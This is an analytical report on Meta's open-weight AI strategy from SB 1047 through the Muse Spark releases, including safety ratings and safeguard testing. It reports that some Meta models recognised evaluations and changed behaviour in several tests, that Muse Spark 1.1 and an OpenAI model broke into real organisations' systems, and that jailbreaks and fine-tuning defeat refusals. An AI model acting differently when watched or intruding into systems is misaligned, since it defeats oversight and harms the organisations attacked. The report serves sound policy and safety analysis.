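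Meta objected to the bill in a five-page letter from Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes the letter as saying that the bill would create "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and place "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". The first complaint was strong, because in 2024 nobody had an agreed test for whether a modified model could help cause a disaster, and a company that had to guess what a court would call reasonable might stop publishing its models. Still, Meta, like Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, had voluntarily promised to do safety testing, as a later California State Senate press release pointed out, but it was unwilling to accept legal liability for how well it did so.

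Wiener defended the bill at the headquarters of Y Combinator, a startup investor. "I support open source," he said, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. Critics had accused the technology giants of drafting the bill, but Wiener replied that big companies "have not been cheerleading". Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'* lists the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM back, among the bill's opponents. Wiener stressed that he was interested only in the largest models and promised an amendment to make this clearer.

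Wiener made several changes to the bill that mattered to open developers. Developers now had to be able to shut down only the copies of a model they controlled, since no company can switch off a copy that someone else has downloaded. The $10 million limit let ordinary startups fine-tune a model without taking on its developer's duties. He also dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for false statements. Meta would still have been responsible for cheap alterations to its models, and Wiener could hardly have removed that responsibility without exempting open models from the bill's main purpose.

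Accelerationists and their investors led the opposition. Fortune (2024) reported that in March, Marc Andreessen had posted a mock argument for treating AI like the atomic bomb, then answered it with "AI isn't nukes, it's math". He wanted companies of every size and open source developers to be free to pursue AI. His firm, a16z, warned in an open letter that the bill would "stifle open-source AI". Wiener accused the firm and Y Combinator of making inflammatory and inaccurate statements, and told Fortune (2024) that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is". In a further letter, a16z predicted that the bill would weaken America's global lead in technology.

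Others opposed the bill without sharing Andreessen's outlook. Mozilla feared, in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), that the bill would concentrate AI further in a few large companies and make it "less safe — not more". Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, reminded Wiener that federal officials had just advised against restricting open weights. In her letter, which the committee's Democrats published, she warned that companies might not release models in California, citing Meta's decision to withhold some new models from Europe.

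Support for the bill followed commercial interest less closely than Zuckerberg's remark about lobbying implied. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold closed models, but OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic said after the amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Hinton and Bengio supported the bill, as did Musk, a month after praising Zuckerberg's essay.

Ball thought Llama 3.1 had discredited the people behind SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm he says largely wrote the bill, had earlier proposed something he called a de facto ban on open models much weaker than this one. Gladstone AI, in a report commissioned by the State Department, had wanted to make publishing such a model a felony. After the release, Ball called the AI safety community's predictions "objectively incorrect". A reader objected that most people worried about AI had never considered models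 of GPT-4's class catastrophic. Ball replied that quite mainstream organisations had, some of them in the previous nine months.

Another of his readers claimed to test models for the federal government and to know that even Llama 2 was dangerous, but would not publish the details. In his reply on Hyperdimensional, Ball doubted that such a danger could have gone unnoticed in a model that millions of people had probed. He was right to give little weight to a finding that nobody could check, but he was writing within days of the release, too early for the absence of a disaster to prove much. His stronger evidence was that people who feared future models, including Mowshowitz, also considered this one safe. They still disagreed with him about whether to write a rule for later models before anyone could show that one was dangerous.

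Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection, which did not concern open weights, was that the bill regulated models by size and cost and ignored how people used them. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. Two months later, Martin Casado of a16z, one of the bill's most forceful opponents, told Fortune (2024) that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the conversation on regulation.

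Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement, and Wiener then wrote SB 53, which turned the companies' voluntary safety promises into law. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it does not hold Meta responsible for what others do to a model they download.

### Llama in the Chinese and American armed forces

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a 13-billion-parameter Llama model for military use. In a paper that June, they had described the result, ChatBIT, which they fine-tuned on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to process intelligence and answer questions to support decisions. They wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the army was using it.

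Meta replied that any use of its models by China's army was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy. It also called the role of a single, outdated American model irrelevant when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, doubted that so few records could have added much.

On 4 November Meta announced that American defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril could use Llama. This was an exception to its ban on military uses, and Meta offered similar terms to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The announcement looked like a response to Reuters because of its timing, but Meta could hardly have arranged partnerships with so many contractors over a weekend.

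Critics of open release had warned that a rival army would use an American company's model, and now one had done so in breach of a licence that could not prevent it. Defenders considered the model old, weak and of little military value, and took the episode as a reason for America's own forces to use Llama. Both descriptions are accurate. Chinese companies had published comparable models by mid-2024, so ChatBIT's makers could have started from one of those, and withholding Llama would probably have made little difference to them.

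The case gives less support to Zuckerberg's argument about espionage. He had written that keeping models closed would not work because China would steal the leading ones. No spy agency would bother to steal a small model of ordinary quality for a research group. Publication made the model available to that group and to every other laboratory in China, as Heim had said it would. Meanwhile, Meta's ban on military use had constrained the Pentagon's contractors, who respect licences, more than the Chinese army.

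### The forecasts and Chinese open models

Zuckerberg made two predictions that people can now check. He expected Llama models to become "the most advanced in the industry" from 2025, and he expected most developers to start mainly using open models after Llama 3.1.

Llama never led the industry. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published the weights of R1, a reasoning model nearly as capable as OpenAI's best public one. Llama 4 disappointed many developers that April and was the last Llama generation. Meta returned to open models in August 2026 with the small Muse Glimmer. When the larger Muse Spark Open followed in October, Meta called it the most capable *American* open-weight model, a much more modest claim than Zuckerberg had made for Llama. By then developers could also download strong Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

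There is less evidence on what developers use. a16z says that 80% of developers who build with open source tools use Chinese ones. That figure supports the firm's campaign for American open source AI, and it does not show how many developers use open models. Menlo Ventures, a large investor in Anthropic, estimated in mid-2025 that businesses ran 13% of their AI work on open models, down from 19% six months before. Menlo has the opposite interest, and its estimate leaves out hobbyists and researchers. Still, the estimate shows no sign of the shift that Zuckerberg expected.

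Zuckerberg's broader idea held up better than his predictions about Meta. Open models became good enough for serious work, and several companies now compete to make them. But he had presented openness as an American advantage, and Chinese companies used the same strategy to overtake Meta. This happened even though SB 1047 never became law, so a16z can't blame the bill for the loss of leadership that the firm had predicted.

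China's rise also changes the marginal-risk argument. When Christopher Manning said in 2023 that withholding LLaMA would achieve little because Falcon was available, he was referring to one slightly better model from a small country. Now anyone can download a capable Chinese model, and they still could if a law stopped only American companies from publishing weights. This is a strong objection to a purely national ban, but it doesn't apply to an international agreement or to a rule for a model that would go well beyond anything already public.

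Zuckerberg now puts more weight on Chinese competition. In August 2026, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), he complained of American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". But in his essay *The Future is for Everyone*, published by Meta that month, he supported keeping export controls on advanced chips, which Platformer notes would give Meta's open models an advantage over Chinese ones. This position is compatible with his 2024 essay, since a government can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than it can stop people copying a file.

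## Muse Spark, closed in April 2026 and opened in October

Zuckerberg published his August 2026 essay alongside Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Before that, Meta had disappointed developers with Llama 4, rebuilt its AI division and launched a closed model.

### From Llama 4 to a closed model

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025. It had entered an experimental version of one, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. That version, which developers could not download, ranked second. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Meta also denied a rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. The episode is a small point in favour of openness, because anyone with the public weights could check Meta's claims about Maverick's performance.

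In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to help run a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. "Superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people. At the end of July, Zuckerberg published a letter about superintelligence, which Fortune (2025) quotes. He still wanted to share its benefits as widely as possible, but expected "novel safety concerns" and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source".

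Safety advocates had been asking Meta for that kind of care since 2023. But the news report *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* pointed to a commercial motive. A company that keeps its weights private has more control over how it makes money from them. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that publishing Llama did not hurt Meta's revenue, but that was before Meta felt it was falling behind its rivals and spent billions to catch up.

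Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without publishing the weights. In a post the same day, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), it described its safety work at length but did not present the closed release as part of that work, and wrote that its standards applied equally to open and closed models. *Life After Llama* attributed the decision to withhold the weights to Meta's product plans, which included interpreting images for billions of people with cameras, answering health questions and competing with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. It called the decision a significant loss for developers, many of whom had built on Llama.

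The commercial explanation therefore fits the public record from April better than the safety one, though Meta's own test results would also have been a good safety reason to keep the model closed.

### How Meta rated the danger

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which the company updated for the launch, sorts models into three levels by how much they could contribute to a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Meta can release a "moderate or lower" model without special safeguards. A "high" model could contribute substantially, so before releasing it Meta must add safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate, and check that they work. A model is "critical" if merely continuing to develop it could contribute substantially, or if it would enable an attack that nothing else could and Meta cannot reduce that risk.

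The ratings below come from two Meta reports, the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of 28 April 2026 and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* of 9 July 2026. "High" means that Meta's tests could not rule out a substantial contribution, which is a cautious standard.

| Area of risk | Muse Spark before safeguards | Muse Spark 1.1 before safeguards | Both models after safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
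| Chemical and biological | High | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | High | Moderate or lower |
| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of practical problems in virology, well above human experts. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1%, so Meta's models had improved a great deal in biology since the company last published one.

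Meta also worked with the AI company Faculty on 44 tasks that would normally hold up someone attempting a chemical or biological attack. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and Meta called a model "possibly enabling" on a task if its answers earned at least half the marks on average. To avoid refusals, the testers used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and added a trick to the instructions. This version reached that threshold on 30 tasks, and the best of three open-weight models, which Meta does not name, reached it on 29.

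This near-tie helps defenders of open release more than anything else Meta published that spring, because it suggests that anyone could already download a model about as useful to an attacker. The result is not conclusive, because the same open-weight model marked all the answers, including its own, and may have scored its own too highly. The models also had no internet access or other tools, so a real attacker could get more help from either. Meta adds that experts disagreed about how high a model would have to score to help an attacker in practice.

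Meta's safeguards against biological misuse worked well in its tests. Meta AI, the finished product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of 501 requests about dangerous biology. When testers disguised the requests with five well-known tricks, all fixed templates, it refused between 92.6% and 99.2%. In a broader test of forbidden requests, an automated attacker that changed its approach over several turns got past Muse Spark 44.6% of the time, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Meta plans to test its biology safeguards against such attackers too.

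According to the report, Meta also left two dangers largely untested because of how it offered the model. It did not test how someone could fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, since users did not have the weights. It postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a well-funded group develop a new biological weapon, because this release was for Meta's own products and did not let users connect other programs to the model. Meta thought the relevant skills mattered most where a model could use scientific software directly. Both choices were reasonable for a hosted chatbot but would not be for a model that people can download.

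In April, Muse Spark failed all ten of the simulated attacks that required it to move through several machines, and Meta judged its cybersecurity risk to be well below the danger level. By July, Meta could no longer rule out high risk for Muse Spark 1.1, the model that broke into a real organisation's systems during testing.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, objected to the first version of the framework because the bar for a cyber catastrophe seemed very high and the promise to act was very general. The updated version is more specific, though not always stricter. Its example of an acceptable result is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of dangerous biology requests, and at least 40% when an attacker uses standard tricks. A model could meet that standard and still give unsafe answers to three in five requests that use those tricks, though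 Muse Spark did far better.

### Balance of power among superintelligences

In *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg applies his balance-of-power argument to AI itself. He had mainly wanted large institutions to check small criminals in 2024, but here he wants billions of people to have superintelligent agents that check companies, governments and one another. He rejects building a single benevolent superintelligence because people disagree about what is good and no system could serve all their values at once.

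His main example is a court case. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. The example works because a trial has two sides, fixed rules and a judge, but it is a poor guide to a pandemic, where the attacker does not have to argue with anyone.

Zuckerberg says the most dangerous scenario is one in which leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Many safety advocates also worry about models that a company uses only internally, and Meta assumes in its own framework that loss of control is about as likely inside a company as after a public release. Zuckerberg wants the models released, while safety advocates generally want outsiders to inspect the work or stop it.

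His argument is also weaker support for publishing weights than it may seem. A laboratory can keep a model secret, let people use it on the company's servers, or publish the weights. The essay's superintelligent lawyers and tutors require only that people can use the model, and Meta plans to provide most of that through a free agent it runs itself. But Meta could change that agent or switch it off, so people who fear concentrated power have reason to want the weights as well.

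Zuckerberg sees a problem with his own proposal. An AI system that improves itself might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity, and could then outmatch everyone else with a small share of the world's computers. If no other system had the improvement, it would match the rest of the world at a share *f* where 100*f* = 1 − *f*, which is about 1%. His solution is for companies to build so much capacity that they can compete in self-improvement while devoting "the significant majority" to people's own goals. By his own figures, a majority would be far too little unless the systems people use also received the improvements. He also mentions that several laboratories might develop self-improving systems at about the same time and check one another, but he doubts that anyone could rely on those systems to be benevolent.

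Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause, rejected Meta's whole approach. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) he asked why Meta thought anyone "could control something exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and urged governments to pause advanced AI development and favour tools that people can control.

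In response to this fear, the essay argues that no single system would be in charge, because many agents with different goals would compete. That helps only if the agents do not all fail in the same way. A billion agents running copies of one model would share its flaws, even if their owners were very different. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this problem by hoping that several laboratories will build models with different values. Aguirre's pause would also be difficult, because rival companies and countries would all have to observe it.

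Zuckerberg also argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to an agent they distrust, so if billions of people use agents for these tasks, the companies must have solved the problem of making AI serve its users. But people often trust products with hidden faults, and a model that behaves well when it suspects a test could have faults that testers miss. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Muse Spark for Meta, found that the model recognised tests more often than any other the group had examined. Meta found signs that this had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations.

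### What Zuckerberg would do about the risks

Safety advocates could partly welcome two proposals in the essay. Laboratories would give the government copies of new models during training, and would provide engineers to help find and repair weaknesses in important systems. Zuckerberg prefers this to a formal review before release, because he thinks delaying American models by even a month could let foreign ones get ahead. He allows that more time might be worthwhile when America has a longer lead. Early access would give defenders a head start, which is especially useful before an open release. However, his plan does not say that officials could stop a release if they found a serious danger.

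The other proposal would have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. Under the April framework, Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk made the release decision, so the change would add a check from outside the AI division. It would be a limited check on Zuckerberg, who acknowledges that Meta is a "founder-controlled company", because a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who disagree with him.

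Zuckerberg is less cautious about biological weapons than Meta's framework, which requires the company to add safeguards before a release. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so, and that Meta should change its strategy if harmful examples begin to appear. But waiting for examples suits a hosted model much better than an open one, which Meta could not recall. He also wants tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new treatments, which would help no matter who published the model.

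Zuckerberg also defends distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, as Stanford's students did to make Alpaca. He wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". In 2023 Meta had protected its own work with a licence that forbade users to improve other language models with Llama 2's output. By 2026 it wanted freedom to learn from competitors. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic had been lobbying the American government for help against large-scale distillation.

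Much of the essay would please an accelerationist, especially the warnings about delay and the complaint that people who build AI talk too much about doom. Seventeen days earlier, Andreessen's firm, a16z, had signed Nvidia's letter defending open weights alongside Meta. But Zuckerberg insists that people must direct most of the world's machine intelligence. That puts him at odds with the founders of e/acc, who say they have no special loyalty to biological life.

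Business reporters were more interested in Meta's position in the market. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, described the new policy as a way to get Meta's AI onto hardware Meta does not control. Thurrott, in *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version of its Most Powerful AI*, thought the existing strategy must be failing. These readings may well be right about Meta's motives, but they have no bearing on whether the release was safe.

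### The break-in at Hugging Face

As evidence that open models help defenders, Zuckerberg mentions that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had recently relied on one to patch vulnerabilities after a security incident. He leaves out that the attacker was an OpenAI model that had broken into the company's systems, and that the model the defenders used was Chinese.

The first detail strengthens Zuckerberg's case in one respect, because OpenAI had kept the attacking model's weights private and the attack still happened. A policy that covers only published weights would miss such dangers. It would also have missed the break-in by Meta's own Muse Spark 1.1, which was closed at the time. Zuckerberg does not mention that break-in either, although Meta had disclosed it five days before the essay.

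The case is evidence that open models are useful in an emergency, because a company can run them on its own machines without asking a supplier. It does not show that they help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face has many skilled engineers and could act at once, unlike the small hospital with old software.

### Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and Muse Wonder

Meta started cautiously with Muse Glimmer, the small model it published with the essay. The model comes under Apache 2.0, a standard open source licence that allows almost any use. A copy of Meta's documentation, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower.

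Meta also promised to publish the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. It had launched that model as a closed product on 5 August, the same day it disclosed the break-in by version 1.1. It released the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. During the ten weeks in between, Meta could watch how people used the model while it could still change it, which is a sensible way to prepare an open release. But Meta had announced its decision to open the model only five days after the launch, when it could have learned very little from users.

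By October, Muse Spark Open was no longer close to Meta's best model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had launched Muse Spark 1.3 in early September without saying whether it would publish the weights. In the same week as the open release, Meta introduced the stronger Muse Wonder and kept it closed. Wang, now the chief AI officer, said that Meta would not open its strongest models but would keep publishing good open ones, according to *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

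Kitson reports that Wang gave Bloomberg two reasons for the decision, security and performance. Security could be a safety reason. Performance sounds more like a wish to keep an advantage over competitors, which Meta's rivals share. Kitson contrasts the decision with Zuckerberg's warning about companies that keep their most powerful models secret. The charge of inconsistency is only partly fair, because Meta let people use Muse Wonder without giving them the weights, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their models.

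Wang expected Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and thought that would be good for America, since he wants open AI development to centre on the United States. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models closely, was also pleased. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), he called it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". He estimated that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had shrunk by roughly half, counting Beam, which the American company Reflection had announced but not yet released. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, he wrote, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than anything from the West.

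### The licence and the European exemption

Muse Spark Open's licence is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. In its announcement, Meta describes "limited commercial terms" under which "many developers" can use the model for free, so others will need some further agreement.

Meta could lose a legal advantage because of these limits. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. Kitson presents the release as a way to benefit from this, but notes that the exemption covers only models that are truly open source and pose no "systemic risk". If a model poses such a risk, all the duties apply, whatever its licence says. Constantin describes frontier models as the point where the exemption ends.

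The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Llama 3.1 had already used almost four times that in 2024. A model with 42 billion active weights, like Muse Spark Open, would reach the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens, at the usual six operations per active weight for each token. Meta did not give the number of tokens in its announcement. The European Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk based on its capabilities.

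The exemption therefore probably helps Muse Glimmer much more than Muse Spark Open. The difference matters to Meta, which has refused to sign the EU's code of practice for AI developers, because the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The rule also matches safety advocates' view that openness should not excuse a very capable model from safety requirements.

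### Whether the safeguards survive a download

Meta had rated Muse Spark's biological risk as moderate only after counting all the protections around the model, most of which depend on Meta running it.

| Protection | On Meta's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Works | Works until someone teaches the model the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Works, with some failures | Fine-tuning can remove it |
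| Filters on questions and answers | Meta applies them | The user can leave them out |
| Watching for repeated misuse | Meta sees the traffic | Nobody sees it, unless a hosting firm runs the model |
| Correcting mistakes after release | Meta replaces the model | Old copies stay in use |

Of these safeguards, filtering the training data is the hardest for an attacker to undo. But Meta had filtered Muse Spark's data, and the model was still rated "high" before the other safeguards were applied. The remaining safeguard is refusals, which researchers had removed from every open model they seriously tried to alter.

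Meta acknowledges that open weights raise their own concerns and says it gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training for that reason. It also says the model met the thresholds for release under its current rules, now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. This could be true for several reasons. Muse Spark Open might contain less knowledge of dangerous biology than earlier versions, which would be surprising in a successor to Muse Spark 1.1. The additional training might resist tampering better than any defence that outsiders have tested. Or Meta might have decided that the model adds little to what other open models can already do. Meta does not say in the announcement which of these it relied on, or how it rated the model before safeguards.

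Meta's April framework sensibly calls for the company, before publishing weights, to consider attackers who continue training the model, and to train the model on dangerous skills itself to find out how capable it could become. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* reports the results of a similar exercise from 2025. If Meta kept this rule in its new framework, it should have comparable results for Muse Spark Open, which would be far more informative than a refusal rate.

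On the day of the release, Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It had also published the report on the original Muse Spark 20 days after the launch. That delay did little harm, because Meta could have withdrawn the model if readers had found a serious mistake. Meta can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded the weights, so outsiders need the report before the release.

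As of early December 2026, no outside organisation appears to have published a safety test of Muse Spark Open. The British and American government institutes have tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, and anyone with enough computing power can now test Meta's model in the same way. This is one of the advantages of publishing weights, although the results will come too late to affect this release.

Meta's best defence is probably that Muse Spark Open added little marginal risk. An open model had nearly matched the original Muse Spark on the 44 attack tasks in April, and by October stronger Chinese models were available. If they are also as good at biology, a criminal gained little from Muse Spark Open. But general rankings do not measure knowledge of dangerous biology, and Meta has not published a comparison of the altered models. The April framework also uses a stricter baseline, which is whether an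 attack would be possible without any general-purpose AI. An equally dangerous Chinese model would therefore not by itself make Meta's model safe to publish.
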